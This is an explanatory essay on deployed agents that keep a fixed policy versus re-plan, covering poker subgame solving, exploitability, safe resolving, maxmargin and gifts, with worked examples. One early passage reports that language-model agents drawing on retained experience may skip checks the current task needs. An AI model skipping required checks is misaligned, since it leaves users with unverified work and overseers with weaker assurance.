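# Fixed policies and online re-planning in deployed AI agents

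## What does it mean for a deployed agent to keep a fixed policy or to re-plan?

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal, reading the result of each action before it takes the next. Its developers can decide how it will act before anyone uses it, or they can leave part of the computation until the agent reaches the situation it has to act in. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, calls these offline and online computation. An offline algorithm works out beforehand what to do in every state, and the agent looks up the answer. An online algorithm computes an answer only for the state the agent has reached. Re-planning is a shorter name for decision-time planning, which Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, define as revising a policy, or building one from scratch, immediately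 before using it.

Suppose a language-model agent has to get an employee to a meeting in Lyon. It plans to buy a seat on the 8:10 train, book a hotel near the office, and send the itinerary to the hosts, but the last seat sells before it can pay. The agent could continue with its plan, using a substitute that its instructions already provide for, such as the next train with a free seat. Or it could reconsider the whole trip from the current situation, and perhaps find that travelling the evening before works better than arriving late. Continuing with the plan takes little computation and is easy to predict. Reconsidering may produce a better trip, but it may also lead to an unexpected hotel bill.

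Poker programs have the same choice, because players in no-limit Texas hold'em can bet almost any amount and no program can store a reply to every bet. In *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) give the example of an opponent who bets $150 against their six-player program Pluribus when its training covered only bets of $100 and $200. The $150 bet is called an off-tree action because the tree of possibilities behind the stored strategy has no branch for it. The program could treat the bet as one of the amounts from its training and look up the stored reply, or it could work out a reply to $150 on the spot. Pluribus takes the first approach only in the first of the four betting rounds, and only when the bet is close to one of those amounts. Otherwise, it searches for a better strategy in real time.

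### Weights, policy and plan

An agent's weights, policy and plan can each stay fixed, and they are easy to confuse. The weights are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. The policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation the agent can distinguish. The plan is a sequence of steps for one task, like the list for the trip to Lyon.

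An agent with a fixed policy can still vary its actions, because only the mapping from situations to action probabilities is fixed. The developers compute this mapping before deployment, and the agent applies it with no further search or learning. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a network trained to play a real-time strategy game in which fog hides most of the map. At each turn, the network uses what the player can see and some memory of earlier turns to assign a probability to each possible move. The agent then samples its move from these probabilities. Its moves depended on what its opponents did rather than following a script. Over two months on the game's public ladder, it came first in all ten weekly standings.

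An agent's policy can change even when its model's weights are frozen. *Memento-Skills* (2026) observes that most language-model agents run on frozen models because continually updating the parameters is costly and complex. Its system retrieves a written skill from an external memory, acts on it through the frozen model, and then revises the skill library based on the result. The same request can therefore lead to different actions a week later, even though the model has not changed. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a frozen model (Mistral Large) with a memory of past verdicts and corrections achieved 2.6 times the single-trial success of a baseline that only looked things up in a static document store. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) extends the idea to the harness, meaning the prompts, memory, workflows and tools around the model, and uses feedback from execution to revise instructions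 and control logic as well.

Such changes are not always improvements. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared adaptation through the model's context with adaptation through its weights on four benchmarks. Adapting through context gave the largest gain of any single method, but retained experience could also encourage agents to skip checks that the current task needed. Unchanged weights are therefore weak evidence that an agent will act as it did in testing.

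We can describe the policy in these systems as fixed if we count memory as part of what the agent observes, since a rule that takes memory as an input need not change when the memory does. But nobody can test the agent on memories that do not exist yet. The practical question is whether the agent treats the same task the same way in the same circumstances, regardless of what happened in earlier tasks.

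Search can also change an agent's behaviour without changing its networks. A searching agent uses its networks to play out possible continuations, estimate how each would end, and shift probability towards the better moves. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program for the board game Stratego that does this before every move while its trained networks stay fixed.

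An agent can also search during play without adapting to a particular opponent. Pluribus searches, but Brown and Sandholm write that it "plays a fixed strategy that does not adapt" to the tendencies it observes in other players, so "fixed" here means non-adaptive and does not rule out search. If a habitual bluffer and a player who never bluffs make identical bets with identical cards on the table, Pluribus treats both hands the same way, because its search starts from the current hand and its own stored strategy and ignores the opponent's record. A program could keep and use such a record, but Brown and Sandholm object that a player who shifts strategy to punish a weakness usually becomes exploitable in turn, since the opponent can change too, and that existing techniques for adapting need too many hands to be practical outside small games.

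Agents can also compute between periods of use. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts decision-time planning with background planning, in which an agent uses a model of its environment to improve itself while it is not acting there. If developers then install the result as a new stored policy, they have made a scheduled update, and users interact with a fixed policy until the next update.

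### Games with hidden information

Games with hidden information, also called imperfect-information games, allow the most exact comparison of stored and fresh computation. In chess, both players see the whole position. At the start of a two-player poker hand, a player who looks at their two cards knows only that the opponent holds one of 1,225 possible pairs from the remaining fifty. The player cannot tell these 1,225 states apart, and together they form an information set. A policy must use the same action probabilities for every state in an information set, so it cannot prescribe a raise against weak hands and a fold against strong ones.

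Hidden information also gives players a reason to randomise. An opponent can call every bet from a player who always bluffs, and fold to any large bet from a player who never does. *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017), which describes the two-player program Libratus, draws the general lesson that an action's value depends on how likely the player is to take it. In chess, by contrast, a good move stays good however often a player makes it.

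A subgame is the part of a game that remains from a given point. In chess, a single position defines it. In poker, it begins from the bets so far and the face-up cards, and it includes every combination of hidden cards consistent with them. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) explains why this makes re-planning harder in poker than in chess. The best strategy in a poker subgame may depend on what the opponent could have obtained in parts of the game that play never reached, so a program cannot rely on the subgame alone to find it.

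A program also cannot solve the whole of a large game beforehand. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, for example, has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points. Developers therefore compute a blueprint, an approximate strategy for the whole game, usually by solving a simplified version of it. Pluribus's simplified game allowed between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision and grouped similar hands together, and computing the blueprint took eight days on a 64-core server. During play, a program can then replace part of the blueprint by computing a new strategy for the subgame it has reached, which is called re-solving or subgame solving. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) still describes a coarse blueprint with refinement during play as a common approach.

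### Exploitability

A best response to a strategy is a strategy that earns the most against it. To find one, the opponent must know all the strategy's probabilities, but does not need to know the hidden cards or the result of the next random draw. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

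Schmid proves that in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins exactly what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy also maximizes a player's expected payoff against the worst possible opponent. A player who uses it has an expected payoff of at least a fixed amount, called the value of the game, against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy picks each option with probability one third, and the value of the game is zero.

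Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee. Brown and Sandholm define it as the player's value at equilibrium minus the value that the player's strategy obtains against a best response:

exploitability(σ) = u(σ\*) − u(σ, BR(σ))

Here σ is the strategy being evaluated, σ\* is an equilibrium, BR(σ) is a best response to σ, and u is the player's expected payoff. The formula includes the equilibrium value because some seats in a game are worse than others, and the measure should exclude losses that no strategy could have avoided.

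Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, scoring one point for a win and minus one for a loss. Against an opponent who always plays paper, the player loses with rock (probability 0.5), ties with paper (0.25) and wins with scissors (0.25), for an average of −0.5 + 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 points per round. An opponent who always played rock would break even, and one who always played scissors would lose 0.25 points per round. Mixing the options would give the opponent a weighted average of these results, which cannot beat paper alone. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. For a player who always chose rock, it would be 1.

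The figure describes the worst case, and a strategy may do much better in practice. The same player wins 0.25 points a round against someone who always plays scissors, while the equilibrium strategy would break even. Schmid adds that exploitability can give the same score to agents of very different strength. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

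The definition also assumes a strategy that could be written as a table with one row for each information set, and an agent that computes during play may not have such a strategy. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) constructs a small game in which this assumption fails. Player 1 secretly picks heads or tails. A public random event then puts Player 2 in situation A or B, where Player 2 also picks heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match. Player 2 is safe as long as their probability of picking heads, averaged over A and B, is one half.

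Suppose a program plays as Player 2. It picks heads in whichever situation it meets first and tails in the other, then repeats those choices from then on. Querying it in both situations gives a table with one heads and one tails, whose exploitability is zero. Yet the program always picks heads in the first match, so an opponent who also picks heads is certain to win that match. No table describes the program, because its choice in A depends on whether it has already been in B. A calculation from the table would not include this loss, though the loss is small here because the program's average result approaches the value of the game as more matches are played.

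The ordinary definition applies to an agent whose answers don't depend on earlier matches, even if it computes each answer afresh. If an agent's answers do depend on earlier matches, Šustr and colleagues propose judging whether, over a whole series of matches, it does at least as well as a fixed equilibrium strategy would. A language-model agent that carries memory from one task to the next is in this second group.

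### Why games serve as evidence, and where they stop

Games are useful here because researchers know all the rules, so they can define the worst case exactly and, in small games, calculate it. They can also run the same situation with and without re-planning as often as they like. Real negotiations and attacks on computer networks also involve hidden information, but nobody can repeat them in this way.

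Calculating a strategy's exploitability exactly requires finding the best response to it, which means going through the entire game tree. This is impractical for the largest games, so researchers use approximate attackers instead. The amount an approximate attacker wins is a lower bound on the strategy's exploitability, since a better attacker might win more.

An equilibrium strategy also loses its guarantee outside two-player zero-sum games. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player independently computes an equilibrium and takes a spot in it, the players probably won't be evenly spaced, and some would have done better elsewhere. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm aimed to beat strong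 humans consistently rather than meet a theoretical target.

Open-ended work also has no rulebook. Sokota and colleagues suggest their method for strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". The trip to Lyon doesn't fit that description, because nobody can list all the actions open to the agent or simulate every ticket seller, hotel and host it might deal with. Most of these people also want the trip to succeed, so a worst-case opponent is a poor model of them, though it is a reasonable model of someone who has set up a fraudulent booking page.

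## Why can re-planning from the current position make an agent easier to exploit?

A chess program can re-plan well without knowing how the game reached its current position, because the board shows everything that affects the rest of the game, apart from a few details such as castling rights. Programmers can therefore break such a game into parts, solve each part separately and combine the answers. This method helped researchers solve checkers in 2007, although the game has 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> states. Two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has only 9 × 10<sup>17</sup>, yet *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) still listed it as unsolved. Nobody knew how to break a poker game into parts safely, because the parts depend on one another.

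### Coin Toss

Brown and Sandholm demonstrate this dependence with a small game called Coin Toss. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only Player 1 sees the result. Player 1 can sell the coin, which earns $0.50 on average if it landed heads and costs $0.50 on average if it landed tails. Otherwise Player 1 plays on, and Player 2 has to guess how the coin landed. Player 2 wins $1 from Player 1 for a correct guess and loses $1 for a wrong one. Player 2 can also forfeit, which loses $1 however the coin landed. Forfeiting never makes sense, but a badly computed strategy may include it.

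If Player 2 always guesses heads, Player 1 will sell every heads coin for 0.50 and play every tails coin for 1, an average of 0.75 per game. If Player 2 always guesses tails, Player 1 will play every heads coin for 1 and sell every tails coin for −0.50, an average of 0.25. Player 2 does best by guessing heads a quarter of the time and tails three quarters of the time. Playing a heads coin then earns Player 1 −1 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 0.50, the same as selling it, and playing a tails coin earns −0.50, also the same as selling it. Player 1 therefore averages zero, and Player 2 cannot do better because Player 1 can always average zero by selling every coin.

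If the sale prices are reversed, so that tails sells for 0.50 and heads for −0.50, Player 2's best strategy also reverses, to guessing heads three quarters of the time and tails one quarter. Player 2 still has the same information, choices and payoffs when guessing. The only change is in the prices for a sale that did not happen, so a program that analyzed only the guessing subgame could not determine which of the two strategies to use.

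### Unsafe re-solving

Suppose Player 2 starts with a poor blueprint that guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits the rest. Playing a heads coin against it earns Player 1 −0.50 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0, and playing a tails coin earns 0.50 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Player 1's best response is to sell heads and play tails, which earns 0.50 with either coin. Because the value of the game is zero, the blueprint's exploitability is also 0.50.

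The blueprint also has Player 1 play three quarters of heads coins and half of tails coins. The obvious way to re-plan is to assume that Player 1 has followed this strategy. Player 1 would then hold heads and play in 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5% of games, and hold tails and play in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Once Player 1 has played, the chance of heads is 37.5 / 62.5, or 60%. Guessing heads therefore wins 0.20 on average and guessing tails loses 0.20, so the re-solved strategy guesses heads every time. Player 1 can then raise the concession from 0.50 to 0.75 by selling heads and playing tails.

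Brown and Sandholm call this method unsafe subgame solving. Its arithmetic is correct, and if Player 1 followed the blueprint, Player 2 would go from losing about 0.06 per game to winning about 0.19. But Player 1 decides which coin outcomes lead to a guess, and Player 2 can't tell which ones Player 1 chose. An opponent who knows how the program re-plans can work out its answer in advance and choose earlier moves that exploit it.

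The problem remains even when the blueprint is an exact equilibrium. Burch and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors played in sequence, where Player 1 chooses secretly and Player 2 then replies. In equilibrium, Player 1 chooses each option a third of the time. Every reply then has an expected payoff of zero, so a solver that takes Player 1's strategy as given may return "always rock" for Player 2. Player 1 can then switch to paper and win every round.

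*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a coin-matching game in which Player 1 scores one point for matching on heads and two for matching on tails. In equilibrium, both players choose heads two thirds of the time. If Player 1 re-plans believing that Player 2 is more likely than that to choose heads, Player 1's best strategy is to always choose heads, and if Player 2 seems less likely to, it is to always choose tails. At exactly two thirds, every strategy looks equally good. A small change in the estimate can therefore switch Player 1 from always heads to always tails, and no estimate makes the mixture that would protect Player 1 the only best strategy.

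### The resolving gadget

Burch and colleagues fixed this by changing the game that the program solves. Their method, called resolving, replaces the assumption about the opponent's past moves with a choice that the opponent makes in the modified game.

The program first lists what the opponent might privately know on entering the subgame, which in Coin Toss is whether the coin landed heads or tails. For each possibility, it calculates the counterfactual best-response value, which is what the opponent would earn by playing to reach the subgame and then playing a best response to the blueprint. In Coin Toss, this value is 0 for heads and 0.50 for tails, as calculated above.

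The program then builds a modified subgame, known as a gadget game. A random draw selects the starting state, with probabilities that depend on chance and the program's earlier moves but not on the opponent's. Heads and tails in Coin Toss are therefore equally likely, instead of 60–40. After seeing their private information, the opponent either terminates, which ends the game and gives them the counterfactual best-response value, or follows, which leads into the original subgame. The program computes an equilibrium of the gadget game, keeps its own strategy and discards the opponent's.

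Always guessing heads is no longer an equilibrium strategy for Player 2 in the gadget game. Player 1 would terminate with heads, for a payoff of 0, and follow with tails, for a payoff of 1, averaging 0.50. Player 2 could hold that average to 0.25 by guessing as in the blueprint.

The strategies that do work are easy to describe. If Player 2 guesses heads with probability *h* and tails with probability *t*, and forfeits otherwise, a heads coin earns 1 − 2*h* by following and a tails coin earns 1 − 2*t*. Neither may exceed what terminating pays:

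1 − 2*h* ≤ 0 and 1 − 2*t* ≤ 0.50, so *h* ≥ 1/2 and *t* ≥ 1/4.

The blueprint meets both conditions, so resolving may return it unchanged, including its pointless forfeits. Resolving may also return an even split between heads and tails, which concedes only 0.25.

Burch and colleagues also wanted to save memory, so resolving can be useful even when it only returns the blueprint. A program could discard its strategy for every subgame, store only the opponent's values at the entrances, and rebuild a subgame's strategy when play reached that subgame. They estimated that a solver using this idea could handle limit hold'em in under 16 gigabytes, whereas storing the complete strategy would take over 200 terabytes.

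### Why the blueprint limits the loss

The safety theorem of Burch and colleagues applies to two-player zero-sum games. Let σ be the blueprint, and let σ′ be the strategy that uses the re-solved answer inside a subgame and the blueprint everywhere else. Write CBV<sub>σ</sub>(*I*) for the opponent's counterfactual best-response value against σ when they enter the subgame with private information *I*. Then:

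if CBV<sub>σ′</sub>(*I*) ≤ CBV<sub>σ</sub>(*I*) for every *I* at the entrance, exploitability(σ′) ≤ exploitability(σ).

The gadget game ensures the condition holds. The opponent can always terminate, so an equilibrium must give them at least the stored values. The program can always play its blueprint, against which following is worth no more than terminating, so an equilibrium cannot give the opponent more than the stored values. The opponent therefore cannot gain from the re-solved strategy with any hand, because if following were worth more than terminating for some hand, they could follow with that hand, terminate with all the others and get more in total than the equilibrium allows.

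The rest of the proof works backwards from the entrance to the subgame. At the opponent's last decision before the subgame, moves that lead elsewhere are worth the same to the opponent as before, and moves that lead into it are worth no more than before, so the best available move is worth no more either. At random events and the program's own earlier moves, the value is an average of later values with the same weights as before, so it cannot rise either. Repeating the argument for each earlier decision shows that the opponent's best result at the start of the game has not risen.

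In Coin Toss, Player 1 can still sell a heads coin for 0.50, and playing it earns at most 0. A tails coin earns at most 0.50. Player 1's average therefore cannot exceed 0.50, the same average the blueprint already allowed.

The theorem limits only how much more a safely re-solved strategy can lose than the blueprint against the worst possible opponent. If the blueprint is bad, the re-solved strategy can be equally bad. Safe re-solving can also do worse than unsafe re-solving against an opponent who behaves as the blueprint predicts.

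### Margins and gifts

Resolving only requires that none of the opponent's values rise. Maxmargin solving, which Moravčík and colleagues introduced in 2016, tries to push them down. The margin for each possible hand is the amount by which the new strategy lowers the opponent's value:

margin(*I*) = CBV<sub>σ</sub>(*I*) − CBV<sub>σ′</sub>(*I*)

Maxmargin chooses the strategy whose smallest margin is as large as possible. Its gadget game has no option to terminate. The opponent picks which private hand to start with, and the program subtracts that hand's blueprint value from every payoff. Since the opponent will pick the hand with the smallest margin, the program has to raise that margin.

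In Coin Toss, Player 2 stops forfeiting. The margins are then 2*h* − 1 for heads and 1.5 − 2*h* for tails, and both equal 0.25 at *h* = 5/8. Player 1 can still sell heads for 0.50 and play tails for 0.25, so the strategy concedes 0.375 on average. This is better than the blueprint but worse than the even split that resolving might have returned.

Kubíček and colleagues show that this can happen more generally. A gadget game usually has infinitely many equilibria, which all have the same value inside the gadget game but can differ greatly in exploitability when the program uses them in the full game. Every equilibrium of the maxmargin gadget is also an equilibrium of the resolving gadget, but in some games a resolving equilibrium is less exploitable than every maxmargin one. Researchers had widely believed that maxmargin was strictly superior.

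The difference arises because an opponent in the gadget game may never follow with certain hands, and the solver can then play badly against those hands without worsening its result there. In the full game, the opponent may well reach the position with them. Kubíček and colleagues therefore require the opponent in the gadget game to take each added action with at least a small probability. This would eliminate the forfeits in Coin Toss, because a forfeit costs Player 2 money whenever Player 1 follows. In their experiments, the refinement cut exploitability by more than half in some cases.

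Neither resolving nor maxmargin accounts for the sale. Against the blueprint, Player 1 earns 0 by playing a heads coin but could earn 0.50 by selling it, so playing it is a mistake worth 0.50 to Player 2. Brown and Sandholm call this amount a gift. Player 2 can safely let Player 1 earn up to 0.50 from playing a heads coin, because Player 1 would still have no reason to prefer playing it to selling it. Their method, reach subgame solving, adds the gift to the opponent's payoff for terminating.

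With the gift included, Player 2 only has to guess heads at least a quarter of the time, instead of half. The best strategy, heads one quarter and tails three quarters, now meets the safety conditions for the first time. Combining gifts with maxmargin does not select it, however. If selling ends the game immediately, the margins become 2*h* − 0.50 and 1.5 − 2*h*, which are equal at *h* = 1/2, and the even split concedes 0.25. (Brown and Sandholm's discussion of gifts prints the best strategy with its two probabilities reversed. Guessing heads three quarters of the time would concede 0.50.)

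The table compares Player 1's average winnings from a best response with what Player 1 would win by following the blueprint.

| Player 2's strategy | Heads | Tails | Forfeit | Conceded to a best response | Conceded if Player 1 follows the blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Unsafe re-solving | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.19 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 0.375 | −0.09 |
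| Maxmargin with gifts | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Equilibrium | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Among the strategies that never forfeit, those that lose less to an opponent who plays a best response also win less from the opponent the blueprint predicts. Unsafe re-solving wins the most from the predicted opponent, but it also loses the most to an opponent who anticipates it.

A program can also use the same gift twice. Brown and Sandholm describe a version of Coin Toss in which, after Player 1 plays, a public random event sends the game to one of two identical guessing subgames. The blueprint guesses heads and tails equally in both, so a heads coin earns 0 if played and 0.50 if sold, and the gift is again 0.50. If Player 2 re-solves only one of the subgames, they can safely guess tails there every time. Playing a heads coin then earns 1 in that subgame and 0 in the other, for an average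 of 0.50, which is no more than selling it. The same reasoning applies in the other subgame, but if Player 2 always guesses tails in both, playing a heads coin earns 1, twice its sale price.

Only one of the subgames occurs in any particular game, but Player 1 has to decide whether to play before knowing which one will follow, and can predict what the program would do in each. A program that re-plans wherever play takes it is therefore as exploitable as one that has re-planned in every subgame, so it must divide the gift between them. It must also allow for the possibility that there is no gift, because if Player 2 would re-plan after a sale too, selling may be worth less to Player 1 than the blueprint indicates. Brown and Sandholm use a lower bound on each gift for this reason.

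### What the guarantee depends on

The proof works only for two-player zero-sum games. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) shows how it fails with a third player. Suppose Anna switches to an action that takes one point from Ben and gives it to Carla, leaving her own score unchanged. Before the switch, Ben could not gain by changing his strategy. Now he can recover a point by choosing another action, so the three strategies are no longer in equilibrium. A check on Ben's best possible result would not detect the problem, because that result is zero both before and after the switch.

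For games with three or more players, Li and Huang prove a weaker guarantee that a program can check after re-solving. It limits how much re-solving can raise the maximum gain, which is the most that any single player could gain by changing strategy. This limit is the sum of what the re-solving player could still have gained in the subgame under the blueprint, the solver's error, the opponents' possible gains over their blueprint values, and any change in the players' total winnings. If the limit is too high, the program keeps its blueprint. In three-player Kuhn poker, a game with very few cards, the standard resolving gadget raised the maximum gain beyond a small tolerance in 29% of updates, and the check caught all of these. Pluribus, the six-player program, re-solves without any such guarantee.

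Even with two players, the payoff for terminating must be the opponent's true best-response value against the blueprint. In Coin Toss, if a program wrongly estimated the tails value at 1 instead of 0.50, always guessing heads would satisfy the resolving conditions, and the supposedly safe method could return that strategy, which concedes 0.75. The blueprint would no longer limit the loss, because the program would be comparing its new strategy with something worse than the blueprint.

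Developers use estimates anyway, partly because true values can take a lot of computation. When the opponent takes an off-tree action, the blueprint has no reply to compute a best response against. Good estimates can also do better than true blueprint values. Suppose Player 2 knew what each coin is worth when both players play perfectly, 0.50 for heads and −0.50 for tails. With these as the payoffs for terminating, the conditions become *h* ≥ 1/4 and *t* ≥ 3/4, and only the equilibrium strategy meets them.

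Such estimates can be accurate even when the strategy behind them is poor. In one simplified form of hold'em, Brown and Sandholm found that Player 2 should win about 37 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand under perfect play. A model 0.02% of the size of the full game produced badly exploitable strategies but put the figure at 35. They prove that maxmargin with estimated values has an exploitability of at most

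exploitability(σ\*) + 2Δ,

where σ\* is the least exploitable strategy obtainable by changing only the subgames, and Δ is the largest error in any estimate. The theorem covers games in which all actions are public. Its bound depends on the quality of the estimates, and nothing in it prevents the result from being worse than the blueprint.

Treating an estimate as exact can also lead to poor choices. Brown and Sandholm give the example of an opponent with two possible hands, with estimated values of 1 and 10. One new strategy would reduce these values to 0.99 and 9.99. Another would raise the weaker hand's value to 1.01 but reduce the stronger hand's to 0. The methods above must choose the first strategy, which gains almost nothing, because the second exceeds a limit by 0.01, even though the limit is uncertain by more than that. Brown and Sandholm address this by randomly sampling the payoffs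 for terminating from a distribution around the estimates.

The solver also has to finish. The theorem concerns an exact equilibrium of the gadget game, and a program with a few seconds per move has only an approximation. Burch and colleagues show that stopping early raises exploitability by at most

(*n* − 1)ε<sub>S</sub> + ε<sub>R</sub>,

where *n* is the number of information sets the opponent may have at the entrance, ε<sub>S</sub> is the most that the opponent could gain at any of them by deviating from the original strategies, and ε<sub>R</sub> is the error in solving the gadget game. A strong blueprint is the hardest to improve, because there is little left to gain and any error may make it worse. When Kubicek and colleagues re-solved with neural networks, their strongest blueprints for two small card games became slightly more exploitable, which they attribute to insufficient solving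 time and to noise in sampling and value estimates. They also study penalties for moving away from the blueprint, which limit how far even an unsafe re-solve can go.

When a program re-solves several times in one game, each re-solve has to start from the results of the previous one. Suppose an opponent holding a king can expect 4 points on entering a subgame, where the next card leads to branch A or branch B with equal probability. The first re-solve might allow the king 6 points in A and 2 in B, which keeps the average at 4. If play reaches B and the program goes back to its original blueprint, the king's blueprint value in B might be 4, and the program could then allow 4 again. The king now averages 5 across both branches, more than under the blueprint, even though each re-solve was safe by its own standard. Kubicek and colleagues therefore carry the updated network weights from each re-solve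 into the next, along with an updated model of which hidden states are likely.

### When there are too many possible states

All these methods need a complete list of the hidden states in the subgame. The list must include some states that the program has already ruled out, because the opponent may not know this and will act accordingly. The program must also consider what the opponent thinks the program knows, so the list is complete only when both players know that the true state is on it, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. In two-player hold'em, the list never exceeds about 1.6 million combinations of hidden cards.

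The complete list of positions can be much longer in other games. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, calculate that one player may be unable to distinguish 10<sup>9</sup> positions, and that the complete list can have 10<sup>18</sup>. They also show that nine steps of reasoning about what the players might believe connect two seemingly unrelated positions, each reached after only two moves by each side, so a safe subgame for either position would have to include the other.

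An earlier paper, *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021), proposes shortening the list with a method called knowledge-limited subgame solving. In the simplest form of the method, the program re-optimises its strategy only for the states that are consistent with its observations, and it is assumed to have followed its blueprint in all others. This makes the computation far smaller, but the assumption is false if the program would have re-planned in those other states as well.

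In a game constructed to show the problem, only Player 1 sees a random number from 1 to *N*. Both players then choose heads or tails, and Player 2 wins if their choices match. The number doesn't affect the payoffs, so Player 1 is safe from exploitation as long as they choose heads and tails equally often, averaged over all the numbers.

Suppose *N* = 100 and the blueprint chooses heads 52% of the time whatever the number. With one point at stake, Player 2 can win an average of 0.04 points per game by always choosing heads. Player 1 now sees the number 37 and re-solves for that case alone, assuming that the other 99 still follow the blueprint. Always choosing tails on 37 would lower the overall frequency of heads from 52% to 51.48%, which is closer to an even split, so Player 1 chooses tails. The same reasoning applies to every other number, so Player 1 always chooses tails, and Player 2 can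 win every game by choosing tails too. Each time it re-solves, Player 1 tries to correct the whole error through that one number, which turns a small error into the largest possible one.

The 2021 paper offers three ways to restore some protection. In one, the program plays the current game from its existing blueprint and uses the re-solved strategy only to update the blueprint for later games. In the example, the re-solve for 37 would become part of the blueprint before the program re-solved for another number. Once three numbers had switched entirely to tails and a fourth had switched most of the way, the overall split would be even and no further correction would be needed. Exploitability never rises from one update to the next. The opponent can influence which part of the blueprint the program improves, but cannot exploit the improvement in the game that prompted it. The drawback of this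 scheduled update is that the program gets no benefit from re-planning in that game.

The program can also decide in advance where it may re-solve, choosing only situations that the opponent can tell apart, so that their corrections cannot add up. In the example, Player 2 cannot tell any of the numbers apart, so the program could re-solve for only one of them and would have to follow the blueprint for the other 99. The blueprint's bound on exploitability still holds, but the program can rarely re-plan.

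Knowledge-limited re-solving is still guaranteed to produce a strategy that no equilibrium strategy of the opponent can beat, but only if the blueprint is an exact equilibrium. An opponent may be able to exploit the new strategy, but only by leaving equilibrium and becoming exploitable too. The guarantee can fail even when the blueprint is very close to an equilibrium. The 52% blueprint in the example is that close, and re-solving still makes it much easier to exploit. In the practical games Zhang and Sandholm tested, however, the method lowered exploitability every time.

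Zhang and Sandholm gave up these guarantees in Obscuro, their Fog of War chess program. It uses a variant that also re-optimises the program's own strategy for some states it has ruled out but the opponent may not have, instead of holding it fixed there. They acknowledge that the variant can fail in the worst case, and point out that safety is hard even to define for Obscuro, because the program has no blueprint for the whole game and at each move improves the unfinished strategy left over from its previous search. They decided against a safe form of knowledge-limited re-solving because it would keep the program close to that leftover strategy, which is often weak.

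## How much does re-solving lower exploitability in games where it can be measured?

Safe re-solving should leave a program no more exploitable than its blueprint, but the theorem doesn't establish how much the program will improve. To measure the improvement exactly, Brown and Sandholm tested their methods on shortened forms of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In the full game, players bet after receiving two private cards, then again after three face-up cards (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river). Flop hold'em ends after the second round of betting and turn hold'em after the third. Both allow only a few bet sizes, but a complete strategy for turn hold'em still takes up 35 gigabytes.

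### Coarse blueprints and exact measurements

The blueprints in these experiments were coarse because they grouped hands. After the flop, a player in flop hold'em can face 1,286,792 combinations of private and face-up cards for each sequence of bets. Brown and Sandholm sorted these into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups, called buckets, and the blueprint had to play every hand in a bucket the same way. Re-solving began when the flop cards appeared (or the turn card, in turn hold'em) and treated every hand separately. Brown and Sandholm then calculated the combined strategy's exploitability in the game without buckets, where an opponent can exploit every distinction the blueprint missed.

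The table gives the results for the finest blueprint in each game, in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), which describes a poker program of that name, says that professional players consider 50 mbb/h a sizeable winning margin.

| Method | Small flop game, 30,000 buckets | Large flop game, 30,000 buckets | Turn game, 20,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
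| Blueprint | 9.1 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe re-solving | 0.6 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Resolving | 5.4 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Reach-maxmargin (maxmargin with gifts) | 4.1 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| Best estimate-based method | 1.7 | 8.8 | 70.7 |

Resolving cut exploitability by 27% to 44%, and reach-maxmargin cut it by 32% to 55%. The best estimate-based method cut it by about 80% in all three games. As in Coin Toss, using good estimates gave better results than using the true values of a poor blueprint, but without the guarantee that comes with using the true values.

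In the large flop game, treating the estimated payoffs for terminating as exact gave an exploitability of 30.1, which is worse than plain resolving. Sampling those payoffs from a distribution around each estimate lowered it to 10.5, and adding gifts lowered it to 9.8. Brown and Sandholm reached 8.8 only by multiplying the gifts by 1,755, the number of distinct flops, which is more than their theorem allows. They did this because dividing a gift safely among the flops wastes most of it, since the share given to many flops goes unused. Multiplying by 1,755 usually helped, but in one test the best multiplier was about 1,000, and multiplying by 100,000 gave a worse result than using no gifts.

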